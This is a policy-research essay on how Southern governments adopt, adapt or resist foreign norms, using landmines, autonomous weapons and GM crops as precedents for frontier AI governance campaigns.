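A later study, *Human Rights Vernacularization in Hong Kong*, adds that people who translate foreign norms into local terms usually face audiences who already have opinions. In 2017 and 2018, many people in Hong Kong already saw human rights as something that distinguished them from mainland Chinese. Working-class activists for gay and transgender rights, who mostly spoke Cantonese, used this belief more skilfully than wealthier activists who mostly spoke English. AI safety campaigners will meet audiences who know AI through voice-cloning fraud, data-labelling jobs or films, and a good translator would probably have to start from what those audiences already know.

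### Blocking and backdoor moves

Local activists sometimes conclude that a campaign meant to help them will do harm. In *Unexpected Power* (2006), the political scientist Shareen Hertel compared two such cases from the 1990s. She found that activists responded either by "blocking", which means openly opposing the campaign, or by quieter "backdoor moves", which means joining the campaign and using it to advance a wider set of demands.

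American activists supported a bill by Senator Tom Harkin to ban imports made with child labour. Bangladeshi development groups and some child workers fought it because it would take away wages that families needed without replacing them. The bill never became law, but it frightened factory owners, and UNICEF later estimated that they had dismissed about 50,000 children. UN agencies and the industry eventually agreed to offer child workers schooling, but the scheme had modest results and did not last, according to Smith (2007) in *Transnational Networks and Changing Human Rights Norms*.

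The backdoor moves happened in Mexico, where Human Rights Watch campaigned against factories near the American border that made women take pregnancy tests. The group treated the tests as sex discrimination. Mexican activists supported the campaign but spoke of a "right to work" and argued that society as a whole should share responsibility for raising children. Mexico's constitution and labour laws gave them a basis for these economic claims that American law did not offer their partners. But the labour provisions of the North American trade agreement could not be enforced, and the factories did not change systematically.

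Hertel argues that three things influence which response local groups choose: how the campaign began, whether it carries a threat, and how far the two sides share an interest in its success. American activists started the Bangladeshi campaign and attached a trade sanction to it. The Mexican campaign had targets in two countries and threatened local workers much less.

In its review of *Unexpected Power* (2007), the website Irenees questions how much power the local groups had. Human Rights Watch never accepted the broader Mexican claims, and the Bangladeshi campaign changed course only when new participants, mainly from Europe, warned that import bans would harm the children. The cases are strong evidence that Southern activists have their own views, but weaker evidence that they can change a large foreign organisation's position.

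By Hertel's reasoning, a moratorium that includes sales is the AI demand most likely to provoke blocking. It could take useful tools away from a clinic or a small software firm in Nairobi, and the people who lost them might have had no part in writing the demand. Backdoor moves are harder to identify. Media Rights Agenda, for example, may have signed the moratorium call to advance its older work on press freedom, or because it also fears human extinction.

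### How causes find foreign patrons

Before a government hears about a norm, somebody has usually decided that the cause deserves money and attention. Clifford Bob's *Merchants of Morality* (2002) describes the competition for foreign support as a harsh market. Tibetans and Uighurs had similar grievances against Beijing, for instance, but Tibetans had the support of film stars and worldwide networks, while Uighurs had very little. His book *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005) concludes that support goes to "the savviest, not the neediest".

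Bob's clearest case is the Ogoni, a minority in the oil-producing Niger Delta. In the early 1990s their leaders asked Greenpeace, Amnesty International and others for help in a dispute over minority rights and oil revenue. The organisations refused, judging the claims unproven, too complicated and too political. The Ogoni leaders then emphasised Shell's pollution, and Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club began to support them. Human rights groups followed when the Nigerian government cracked down in 1993. The government executed the movement's leader, Ken Saro-Wiwa, in 1995.

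The support had drawbacks, and some of the movement's backers complained that its original demand, political autonomy, had almost disappeared from view abroad. Foreign attention can also strengthen a leader who speaks good English over rivals who don't, and distance an elite that travels abroad from the people at home. Bob's cases don't fully settle whether clever marketing or unusual leaders mattered more, since Saro-Wiwa was responsible for much of the marketing.

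The political scientist Charli Carpenter examined the same selection from the patrons' side in *"Lost" Causes* (2014), where she asks why advocacy networks take up some problems and ignore others that seem just as serious. One of her earlier examples was children born of wartime rape, whom the big child-protection agencies largely ignored. Smaller groups tend to wait for a few well-connected organisations to endorse an issue. In focus groups, practitioners told Carpenter and her colleagues that merit and evidence mattered, but so did relations inside the network, such as whether an issue belonged to another organisation or would embarrass an ally.

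AI safety also has hubs and funders, so similar pressures are likely. A Ghanaian group worried about mobile-money fraud may find that work on "loss of control" is easier to fund, and may describe its fraud work in those terms in its next proposal. Groups in London and Accra may therefore use the same vocabulary without sharing the same concerns, so shared vocabulary is poor evidence of agreement. Adopting a foreign funder's phrases can also backfire, because officials who recognise them may decide that the group is what Acharya calls a stooge.

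### Opponents and rival camps

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle begins with people who promote a norm. Alan Bloomfield's *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2016) studies antipreneurs, who organise to stop a norm and defend the existing state of affairs. They have some built-in advantages, since campaigners must persuade many governments to act, while antipreneurs need only create enough doubt to delay a decision. In bodies that work by consensus, one determined state may be enough to do this. Bloomfield places "creative resisters", who accept some change in order to limit the rest, in the middle of his spectrum of actors.

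Inaction on AI favours companies, which can generally release a model unless a law prevents it. A government that keeps its own rules light, as Milei has promised in Argentina, is not an antipreneur unless it also recruits other governments, proposes weaker wording or holds up a joint text. Opponents can also work from inside an institution. Reiners, in *Hard(er) Times for Human Rights Advocacy in Global Governance*, describes a push to reinterpret human rights amid rising nationalist populism.

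Opposition to a norm may eventually divide states into rival camps. Jonathan Symons and Dennis Altman call this polarisation in *International norm polarization* (2015), which deals with the rights of sexual minorities. At the UN General Assembly in 2008, 66 states supported a declaration against violence and discrimination based on sexual orientation, and 57 backed a counter-statement. Each group rewarded its members for conforming, so the peer pressure that ordinarily drives a norm cascade pushed the groups further apart.

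Polarisation is a particular danger for AI campaigners who rely on Western governments to raise their demands. If independent testing became known as a Western project, some governments could reject it to show solidarity with others, without disputing that it works. More Western pressure would then increase their resistance. Polarisation would be evident if countries' positions followed their alliances more closely than their exposure to AI, and hardened after foreign criticism.

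### Signing without doing

In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), the sociologist John Meyer and three colleagues imagine explorers discovering an unknown society on a remote island. They suggest that experts would arrive to help and that the society would soon have a constitution, ministries, a school system and official statistics, because modern states are expected to have them. Many of these arrangements would suit local conditions poorly. They call the resulting gap between formal policy and actual practice "decoupling" and consider it normal.

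Decoupling, or adopting a norm without putting it into practice, does not always involve bad faith, as with the country that has a testing rule but no testers. Ministers who open an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but never staff it may be sincere or may only want an invitation to the next summit. Outsiders may be unable to tell which for some time.

Governments sometimes come to honor commitments that were empty when they made them. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found that ratifying human rights treaties often did nothing to improve a government's conduct, but that practice was better in countries with stronger links to international civil society.

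Localisation and decoupling are easy to confuse because in both cases a government's practice differs from the foreign model. A government that localises a norm tends to change the wording, defend the changes and spend money on its version, whereas one that decouples, adopting the norm only for appearance, may copy the original almost word for word and then do nothing. Close imitation is therefore a reason for suspicion until someone has checked whether the government has assigned staff, spent money and made decisions to carry out the norm.

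The table uses the example of a request to adopt independent testing of AI models. A government can move from one outcome to another, and may respond differently to other norms.

| Outcome | What the government does | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | Accepts the norm in substantially its original form and follows it | Outside testers examine models, and officials delay or refuse one that fails, even at some cost |
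| Localisation | Reworks the norm to fit local beliefs and institutions, and keeps its core | The rule differs openly from the foreign model, local officials or experts defend the differences, and testing by outsiders takes place |
| Signature without practice | Endorses the norm and changes little or nothing | A statement, law or institute exists, but has no testers, budget or decisions to show after a reasonable time |
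| Organised rejection | Opposes the norm and works to stop others from adopting it | Officials recruit allies, vote against texts, block consensus or press for wording that removes the obligation |
| Rival norm | Promotes a different standard for the same problem | Officials propose their own rule, such as a right to cut off foreign models, and other governments begin to cite or copy it |

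## How did bans on landmines and autonomous weapons win support in the Global South?

Finnemore and Sikkink based their account of norm cascades partly on the landmine ban, so the ban is not an independent test of it. The campaign against autonomous weapons is a better test because it began in 2012, long after they published. Several veterans of the landmine campaign helped start it. Southern governments cast most of the votes for both causes. The landmine campaign won a treaty after about five years, but the campaign against autonomous weapons still has none after thirteen years of talks.

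### A campaign without a headquarters

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, and it can stay live for decades after the soldiers who laid it have left. In the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimated that mines killed or maimed about 2,000 people a month. Most were civilians, in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan.

Six organisations, three from the United States and one each from France, Germany and Britain, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Campaigns that start in the North risk the kind of blocking that Hertel described in Bangladesh, but this one met very little. Several of its founders had spent years fitting artificial limbs or clearing mines in the affected countries. A ban threatened nobody's wages there and was expected to bring money for clearance.

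The landmine campaign demanded a complete ban on making, storing, selling and using the mines. Its slogan at the final negotiations was "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes". Within five years it had member groups in about sixty countries. It had no central office, and each national campaign chose its own members, raised its own money and decided how to approach its own government. Jody Williams, the American activist who coordinated them, kept in touch largely by fax.

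This arrangement let a Cambodian or Mozambican group present the ban as its own cause. It involved less localisation than Acharya's theory might suggest, though, because the national campaigns varied their arguments and methods but not the content of the norm. They may have had no need to change it, since few societies had beliefs that favoured mines, and governments already accepted that armies should not kill civilians indiscriminately. Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) describes how campaigners grafted the ban onto that principle and onto the stigma against chemical weapons.

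Landmine survivors made much of the argument for a ban. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who lost both legs to a mine in 1982 as a resistance soldier, lobbied diplomats and later accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf. His case closely fits Keck and Sikkink's finding about bodily harm and short causal chains, since nobody needed an expert to explain how a mine had injured him.

Campaigners still had to deal with generals who thought mines were useful. In 1996 the ICRC published a study by a retired British brigadier, which dozens of other officers endorsed. It concluded that mines had rarely decided a battle and often harmed the army that laid them. Most governments had armies with no strong attachment to mines, and the study made a ban look like a small military sacrifice to those governments.

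### Africa and the tipping point

The first attempt to ban landmines failed in Geneva. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, works by consensus. Its members reviewed the rules on mines in 1995 and 1996 and tightened them, but did not ban mines outright. By then, about 40 governments favoured a ban.

Canada invited those governments to Ottawa in October 1996, and 50 came as full participants. At the end of the meeting, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised nearly everyone by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Only states that had accepted the aim of a ban could take part in the talks that followed, while others could observe. Negotiators could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. Opponents of the ban, Bloomfield's antipreneurs, therefore lost their main advantage.

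African governments acted early and partly as a group. The campaign held its international conference in Maputo, the capital of Mozambique, in February 1997. South Africa, which had manufactured mines under apartheid, announced a ban a few days before the conference, and Mozambique announced one during it. In May the Organisation of African Unity, the forerunner of the African Union, brought experts from more than 40 states to Kempton Park, near Johannesburg. They called on every African state to sign the treaty and proposed making the continent a mine-free zone.

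Finnemore and Sikkink date the tipping point to that same month, when the number of states supporting the ban reached 60, close to their threshold of a third of all states. Support had taken four and a half years to reach that level. By the end of June, 97 states had signed a declaration in Brussels in favour of the treaty, and on 3 and 4 December, seven months after support reached 60, 122 states signed the treaty itself.

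The jump in support looks like a cascade, but the growing worldwide total may not have caused it. Nearly a third of the eventual signatories were African, and many of them had just heard their neighbours commit themselves at Kempton Park. They may have responded more to those neighbours than to the worldwide total, as rioters in Granovetter's model can respond more to friends than to the rest of the crowd. Britain's new Labour government also came out in support of the ban in May 1997, and Axworthy's deadline was approaching for every government. A researcher with only the monthly totals could not separate these causes.

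Jacob Selebi, a South African diplomat, chaired the final negotiations in Oslo that September. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. Most delegations refused, and the United States pulled out the day before the talks ended.

### Who stayed out and who left

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Myanmar and the two Koreas have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In Africa, only Egypt, Libya and Morocco, which has a long line of mines in Western Sahara, have stayed out. Within the Global South, then, support was fairly closely linked to how much a country's army stood to lose by giving up mines. Armies that relied on mines along a hostile border kept them, even when their diplomats sympathised with the victims.

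The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the ban also influenced some countries that did not join. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and hardly used any after the 1991 Gulf War. But Russia has laid mines in Ukraine on a very large scale since 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty.

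Five European countries that border Russia have left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026, each after giving the UN the required six months' notice. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension.

Their departure is an example of the decay McKeown described. These governments accepted the ban when it required little sacrifice, and reconsidered once a neighbour that had never accepted the ban went to war. Eight months after leaving the landmine treaty, Finland joined Norway in launching the call for control of frontier AI.

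### Pakistan's proposal

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the UN definition of autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A group of NGOs formed a coalition against these weapons in October 2012, and Williams was among the founders. They launched it publicly in London in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which now has more than 250 member organisations.

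In May 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and UN human rights investigator, asked the Human Rights Council for a moratorium on developing autonomous weapons. In the debate on his report, Pakistan became the first state to call for a complete ban.

Pakistan supported a ban on autonomous weapons, although it had not joined the landmine treaty and kept its mines on the Indian border. These positions are consistent, because Pakistan owned mines but expected stronger powers to use autonomous weapons, as the United States had used remotely piloted drones in Pakistan's tribal areas since 2004. Its support for the ban is close to Acharya's idea of norm subsidiarity, or rule-making in self-defence.

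Other Southern governments followed Pakistan in supporting a ban before most Northern ones did. By 2020, 30 states wanted a ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots*, and only two of them, Austria and the Holy See, were European. Few of the 30 had the strong domestic movement that Finnemore and Sikkink expected of early adopters. Fear that these weapons would be used against them seems a better explanation.

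### Declarations from Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown

The expert talks on autonomous weapons took place under the CCW in Geneva, where small delegations struggle to be heard. Supporters of a treaty turned to regional meetings. In February 2023 Costa Rica's government and FUNPADEM, a local peace foundation, held a conference in Belén. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states endorsed the resulting communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024). That September, 15 Caribbean states endorsed a declaration of CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, in Trinidad and Tobago. Sierra Leone hosted members of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, in Freetown in April 2024, and they issued a similar communiqué.

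The Belén text asked for "prohibitions and regulations", the two-part approach that the ICRC and the international campaign favoured. Borrowed wording would normally suggest emulation, and foreign campaigners did support the regional meetings. But the hosts' later actions are better evidence that they had made the position their own. In 2025 Austria and 30 other states sponsored a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists all three hosts, Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone, among the sponsors. Twelve of the sponsors were Latin American or Caribbean.

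Only two, Sierra Leone and Cabo Verde, were African. African support was weak compared with the landmine campaign, even though autonomous weapons are already used in African wars. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) reports that African policymakers worry about these weapons but mostly discuss them in private. It recommends that the African Union take part in the UN talks, as the Organisation of African Unity did effectively on mines.

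One reason for the silence may be that African governments are buying drones themselves. Tombe and Kilungu note that Ethiopia used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones in Tigray and that Mali used them against separatists in Kidal. Human operators still control those models, but a government that has just gained territory with them may not want a treaty that limits later versions. When the UN first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, Mali and Niger opposed the resolution in committee, along with India, Russia and Belarus. By the time of the Freetown meeting, Mali and Niger had also announced that they were leaving ECOWAS.

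### Three years of lopsided votes

About a third of the UN's members do not belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, argued for discussions among all states rather than only the convention's 128 parties. Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that many governments also told the Secretary-General in writing that they were tired of the Geneva talks. In 2023 Austria and its partners took the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Disarmament resolutions there go first to a vote in the First Committee, where every member state has a seat, and then to the full Assembly.

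| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

In October 2026 the committee approved a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These numbers have barely changed, so they do not show a cascade. Almost every government that has voted yes did so at the first opportunity, probably because the resolutions asked for little. None of them started negotiations. The 2023 resolution requested a report from the Secretary-General. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York, the first on this subject to include all states (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The 2025 resolution only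 encouraged states to hold further exchanges, which disappointed Stop Killer Robots.

In August 2026 the coalition counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). But just over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text from the expert talks. The smaller number is more informative because it was up from 42 in September 2025. If there is a cascade on autonomous weapons, it is recent and among these states.

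The 130 states are about two-thirds of the UN's members, twice Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold. Support passed that threshold years ago without producing a treaty. The count leaves out what they called critical states, which moved in the other direction. On a separate resolution about military uses of AI, the United States voted yes in 2024 but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting no in 2025, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States objected that the resolution might lead towards a global governance regime.

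### Geneva, November 2026

In 2023, Guterres and the ICRC asked governments to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The CCW's expert group agreed a text in September 2026, by consensus among 128 states, as the Dutch foreign minister announced and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The last realistic chance to begin a treaty on time was the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

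Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots listed 98 states as supporting binding rules or open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covered the weapons. Israel also opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

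Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates met informally for the rest of the week. The fullest account of the drafting is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his sequence of drafts is specific and fits other observers' reports.

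By Thursday evening, somebody had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight the majority retreated from a protocol to an instrument that "presumed" a protocol, and then to an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at around two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia rejected those words too. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

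The expert group will therefore "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. States will decide later whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree a clear mandate. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss ambassador has a point, because the convention's members had never before committed to producing an instrument on these weapons. But Russia and the United States have kept their veto over its contents.

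The landmine campaign was in almost the same position in May 1996. It was working under the same convention and consensus rule, and the holdouts had worn down the majority. Five months later Canada called the meeting in Ottawa. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says the most committed states are increasingly willing to negotiate outside the convention, but that much depends on the next two years of talks.

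There is also a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, any state can propose a new protocol in writing, and a negotiating conference follows if a majority of the members, or 65 states, agree. About 70 states were ready to negotiate on the draft text, and 66 of them were members. They may not all be willing to defy the United States and Russia, and voting to go ahead without those two is a much bigger commitment than being ready to negotiate. Still, the pro-treaty states probably had enough votes in November and chose to keep seeking consensus.

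The best argument for their patience is that a treaty without the main producers would not restrict the most advanced weapons. It would still bind armies that buy autonomous weapons, and a smaller market might discourage manufacturers in countries such as Turkey, but its members would gain less than members of the landmine treaty did.

### What helped, and whether frontier AI has it

Five conditions seem to explain most of the Southern support for these two campaigns. Frontier AI meets some of them only for certain norms.

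| Condition | Landmines | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes. Survivors campaigned themselves | Partly. Drones kill many people, but few confirmed cases involve a machine that chose the target | Partly. Fraud and deepfakes have victims, loss of control does not |
| Low cost to most adopters | Yes, except on hostile borders | Mostly, but rising as more armies buy drones | Yes for testing and incident reports, no for a halt to sales |
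| Regional ownership | Strong in Africa | Strong in Latin America and the Caribbean, weaker in Africa | Little so far |
| A simple demand | Yes, a total ban on one object | A simple slogan with a complicated treaty behind it | No. Campaigners want different things |
| A forum where each state has a vote | Yes, in the Ottawa talks | In the General Assembly, but not in Geneva | In the General Assembly, where states are divided |

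The comparison allows a few guesses, but two campaigns are too few to show how much each condition matters, and a list of conditions drawn up after the outcomes are known makes events look tidier than they were.

Visible victims helped build support for the landmine ban, but they were less necessary for a ban on autonomous weapons. Pakistan called for one before anyone could identify a person whom such a weapon had killed. Tombe and Kilungu trace one of the first documented uses to Libya in 2020, but the UN investigators who reported it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone on their own. Campaigners and UN officials now often discuss ordinary drone strikes alongside autonomous weapons. Deen's article on the Geneva talks, for instance, describes attacks in Sudan that reportedly killed at least 19 people, including ten children, over one weekend. These deaths make the danger of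 autonomous weapons easy to imagine, even though a human operator may have chosen each target.

AI safety campaigners could do the same by pointing to harms that people already know, such as voice-cloning fraud, and arguing that worse will follow. But a listener in Lagos might reasonably conclude that the remedy is better policing of fraud. It is much easier for someone who has seen a drone strike to imagine a drone without a pilot than for someone who knows about voice-cloning fraud to imagine worse harms from AI.

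Differences in what governments had to give up better explain which ones joined. Mozambique had less to lose than India by banning mines, and Barbados would probably have less to lose than India by supporting limits on AI. AI campaigners' greatest advantage is that most Southern governments would lose little by accepting independent testing of frontier models. But the withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that this kind of support may not last. A government that endorses testing today may change its mind in five years if its hospitals run on a foreign model whose developer refuses outside testers.

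Frontier AI compares worst on simplicity. An inspector can hold a mine in one hand, and a government either has a stockpile or does not. Whether a drone is autonomous depends on software that its owner can change overnight, which is why the coalition's demands grew from a slogan into rules about "meaningful human control". Campaigners do not even define frontier AI the same way. The simplest demand is a moratorium, and PauseAI, whose national groups somewhat resemble those of the landmine campaign, has built its message on it. But a moratorium would also require governments to give up more than any other demand. Landmine campaigners never faced that trade-off, because their simplest demand required most governments to give up little.

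Regional ownership is easier to create than the other conditions. Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone each created it with one conference. Similar meetings on frontier AI could give governments their own text to defend at the UN. The foreign campaigners who paid for such meetings would have to accept whatever the governments wrote, which might focus more on access to models than on limits on them.

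The clearest difference between the treaty of 1997 and the failure of 2026 is the forum. States agreed on mines once they moved to talks that nobody could veto, and they have not yet moved to such talks on autonomous weapons. Every state can vote on AI in the General Assembly, but the majority there is much smaller. On 25 November 2026, two days after the Bridgetown summit, one of its committees approved a draft on the governance of civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is also open to all members, but it holds discussions and does not negotiate treaties. Johnson reports that it will meet for a second time in New York in May 2027.

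A group of willing states could also leave the UN's forums and write its own agreement, as the group led by Canada did with the landmine treaty. Norway, which hosted the final landmine negotiations, could start with the states that signed the call it issued with Finland. They would need to agree on a measure they could apply to foreign AI models within their own borders.

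## Why did some Southern governments reject imported rules on crops, dams and rights?

Genetically modified (GM) crops offer a precedent for governments that want to apply an AI rule to foreign models inside their own borders. As with frontier AI, a few mostly American companies led the technology, and people disagreed about how much caution it needed. European governments and campaigners favoured the precautionary principle, which lets a government restrict a product before anyone has shown that it does harm. The United States thought governments should have scientific evidence of a risk before blocking imports. Southern governments faced pressure from both sides, and a government that refused one foreign norm was often accepting another.

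### The African draft of the Cartagena Protocol

In January 2000, governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in Montreal, which covers trade in living GM organisms. An exporter of GM seed must notify the importing country and get its consent before the first shipment, and the importer may refuse even if the science is uncertain. A lighter procedure applies to GM grain for food or animal feed.

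The protocol was partly an African creation. In *Biosafety negotiations*, Egziabher, the Ethiopian biologist who led the African negotiators, recounts that the African Group asked his delegation in 1996 to prepare a draft. Other delegates assumed that Greenpeace or the Third World Network, an NGO based in Malaysia, had written it. Egziabher maintains that Africans wrote it themselves, but he acknowledges outside help. The Third World Network helped set up the workshop where African officials reviewed the draft, and the Gaia Foundation in London passed messages between African delegations because telephone links within Africa were so poor. Egziabher is defending his own work, but his account of this help suggests that he was not trying to hide foreign influence.

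Developing countries did not all want the same biosafety protocol, and their positions followed what their farmers sold more closely than any shared Southern outlook. Egziabher's *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations* describes a split into three blocs at the Cartagena talks in February 1999. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay belonged to the Miami Group of grain exporters with the United States, Canada and Australia, and this group opposed regulation. Most other developing countries and China wanted strict rules. South Africa was about to start growing GM crops, and its official at the African workshop argued for free trade in them.

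The African negotiators also won a substantive change. The Cartagena text would have exempted GM medicines, laboratory organisms and goods in transit from nearly all the protocol's articles. Egziabher's side insisted that exemptions should apply only to the consent procedure, and the final text mostly does this.

### Zambia's refusal of food aid

Two years later a drought left about 14 million people in southern Africa at risk of famine. The United States supplied most of the World Food Programme's grain for the region, and its maize contained GM varieties. Zambia needed 21,000 tonnes of food aid a month for more than 2.5 million people, according to a BBC report in GMWatch's *Famine-hit Zambia rejects GM food aid*. President Levy Mwanawasa refused the maize in August 2002, and his government confirmed the decision that autumn.

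The Third World Network reported at the time that he refused the aid because he feared for people's health, for local maize varieties that might cross with the GM ones, and for Zambia's exports to Europe. He also cited a national meeting in Lusaka on 12 August, at which NGOs, farmers and others had discussed the aid. Mail & Guardian's *GM food refusal sets precedent* (2002) recounts that environmental and development groups praised him for standing up to American pressure, while critics accused him of grandstanding at the expense of hungry families. The Zambian opposition said that people would die, but how many died because of the refusal, if any, remains disputed.

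Poor rural Zambians suffered the consequences. The World Food Programme could already feed only half of those in need, and now had to find other grain. Some people broke into the stores and took the maize, according to ENN's *Uganda learns from Zambian GM food controversy*. This was a fairly direct sign that they either did not share the government's view of the risk or were too hungry to care about it.

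Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique had similar doubts but accepted the maize on condition that it was milled first, because milled grain cannot be planted. In Acharya's terms, they localised the precautionary norm by keeping the protection for local crops and dropping the objection to eating GM food. Zambia refused milled maize as well.

### Whose caution was it?

The American political scientist Robert Paarlberg gave the best-known explanation of such decisions in *Starved for Science* (2008). Nearly two-thirds of Africans worked in agriculture, but they produced about 20 per cent less per head than in 1970, according to the Belfer Center's summary of the book. Paarlberg argues that African governments spent too little on their own agricultural science and so relied on foreign assistance, mostly European. They adopted European caution about GM crops along with the aid. European consumers could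 do without GM food because they were already well fed, while African farmers went without drought-tolerant and pest-resistant crops that might have helped them.

There is good evidence that Europeans influenced Zambia's decision to refuse GM food aid. Paarlberg reports that British supermarkets warned Agriflora, a Lusaka company that sold them organic baby corn, that the aid could endanger its exports. Agriflora and other exporters then lobbied President Mwanawasa. *Zambia's GM food fear traced to UK* (Coghlan, 2003) reports that a Zambian scientist visiting Europe attributed the decision mainly to doubts raised by the British Medical Association. American officials accused European governments and NGOs of "poisoning" African opinion.

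Other scholars place more weight on African choices and American motives. Bowman's *Sovereignty, Risk and Biotechnology* (2015) draws on oral history interviews with Zambian scientists and policy makers and treats the refusal as a dispute over sovereignty and risk. Zerbe's *Feeding the famine* (2004) argues that American food aid served to promote biotechnology in the region, which would make Zambian suspicion reasonable. GMWatch's *Africa's biotechnology battle*, a review of Paarlberg, accepts that African agriculture had lacked investment but calls the book one-sided, because by then the debate had settled on the view that GM crops are useful in some places but no panacea. GMWatch campaigns against GM food, though the review is moderate.

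The baby corn case supports both sides. The pressure came from British supermarkets, but Zambian companies wanted to keep their customers, so a president who listened to those exporters was not simply obeying foreigners. European money does not explain everything, because countries with similar ties to Europe made different choices. South Africa sells a lot of farm produce to Europe and has grown GM maize for more than two decades. Burkina Faso, a former French colony that depended heavily on European aid, adopted GM cotton in 2008 and dropped it in 2016 because its fibres were shorter and sold for less. Paarlberg's argument is stronger for governments that had few scientists to assess the crops and so had to decide which foreigners to trust.

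The British Medical Association softened its position on GM food in 2004. Zambia kept restricting GM crops, so by then it no longer needed the association's doubts to justify its policy.

### Kenya's ban in the courts

Kenya's cabinet banned GM food imports and open cultivation on 8 November 2012. The country already had a 2009 Biosafety Act and a National Biosafety Authority to assess products one at a time. The health minister, Beth Mugo, cited a French study that linked GM food to cancer in rats, according to allAfrica. Other scientists criticised the study's small groups and tumour-prone rats, and the journal retracted it a year later. A government taskforce reported on the ban in 2014, but the government never published the report, as the judges noted in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (Kenya Law, 2025).

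President William Ruto's cabinet lifted the ban in October 2022, during another drought. At least four lawsuits followed, including ones from the Kenya Peasants League and the Law Society of Kenya. One court ruled in October 2023 that Kenya's safety rules were adequate, and in November 2024 the High Court dismissed the remaining petitions because it thought the 2023 ruling had settled the matter. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended the policy again until it could hear the League's appeal.

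The appeal judges relied on the precautionary principle. GM crops breed with other varieties and farmers share seed, so Kenya could not easily remove them if the League won. The judges thought this justified a delay of "a couple of months". Seventeen months later the ban was still restricting imports, according to *Dry Weather Decimates Kenyan Harvest* (Gitonga and Kimitei, 2026), a report from the US Department of Agriculture's Nairobi office. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. The reasoning would apply less well to a model that stays on its developer's servers.

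Kenya's ban on GM maize imports has greater drawbacks after the poor 2026 harvest. Gitonga and Kimitei cut their forecast of the country's maize crop by 51 per cent, to 2.2 million tonnes, and expect it to need record imports of 2.3 million. South Africa has plenty of the white maize that most Kenyans eat, but most of South Africa's crop is GM. In *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports*, Sihlobo (2026) urges Kenya to change its policy. He is South Africa's presidential envoy on agriculture and chief economist of an agricultural business chamber, so a Kenyan critic could easily dismiss his advice as an attempt to sell South African maize.

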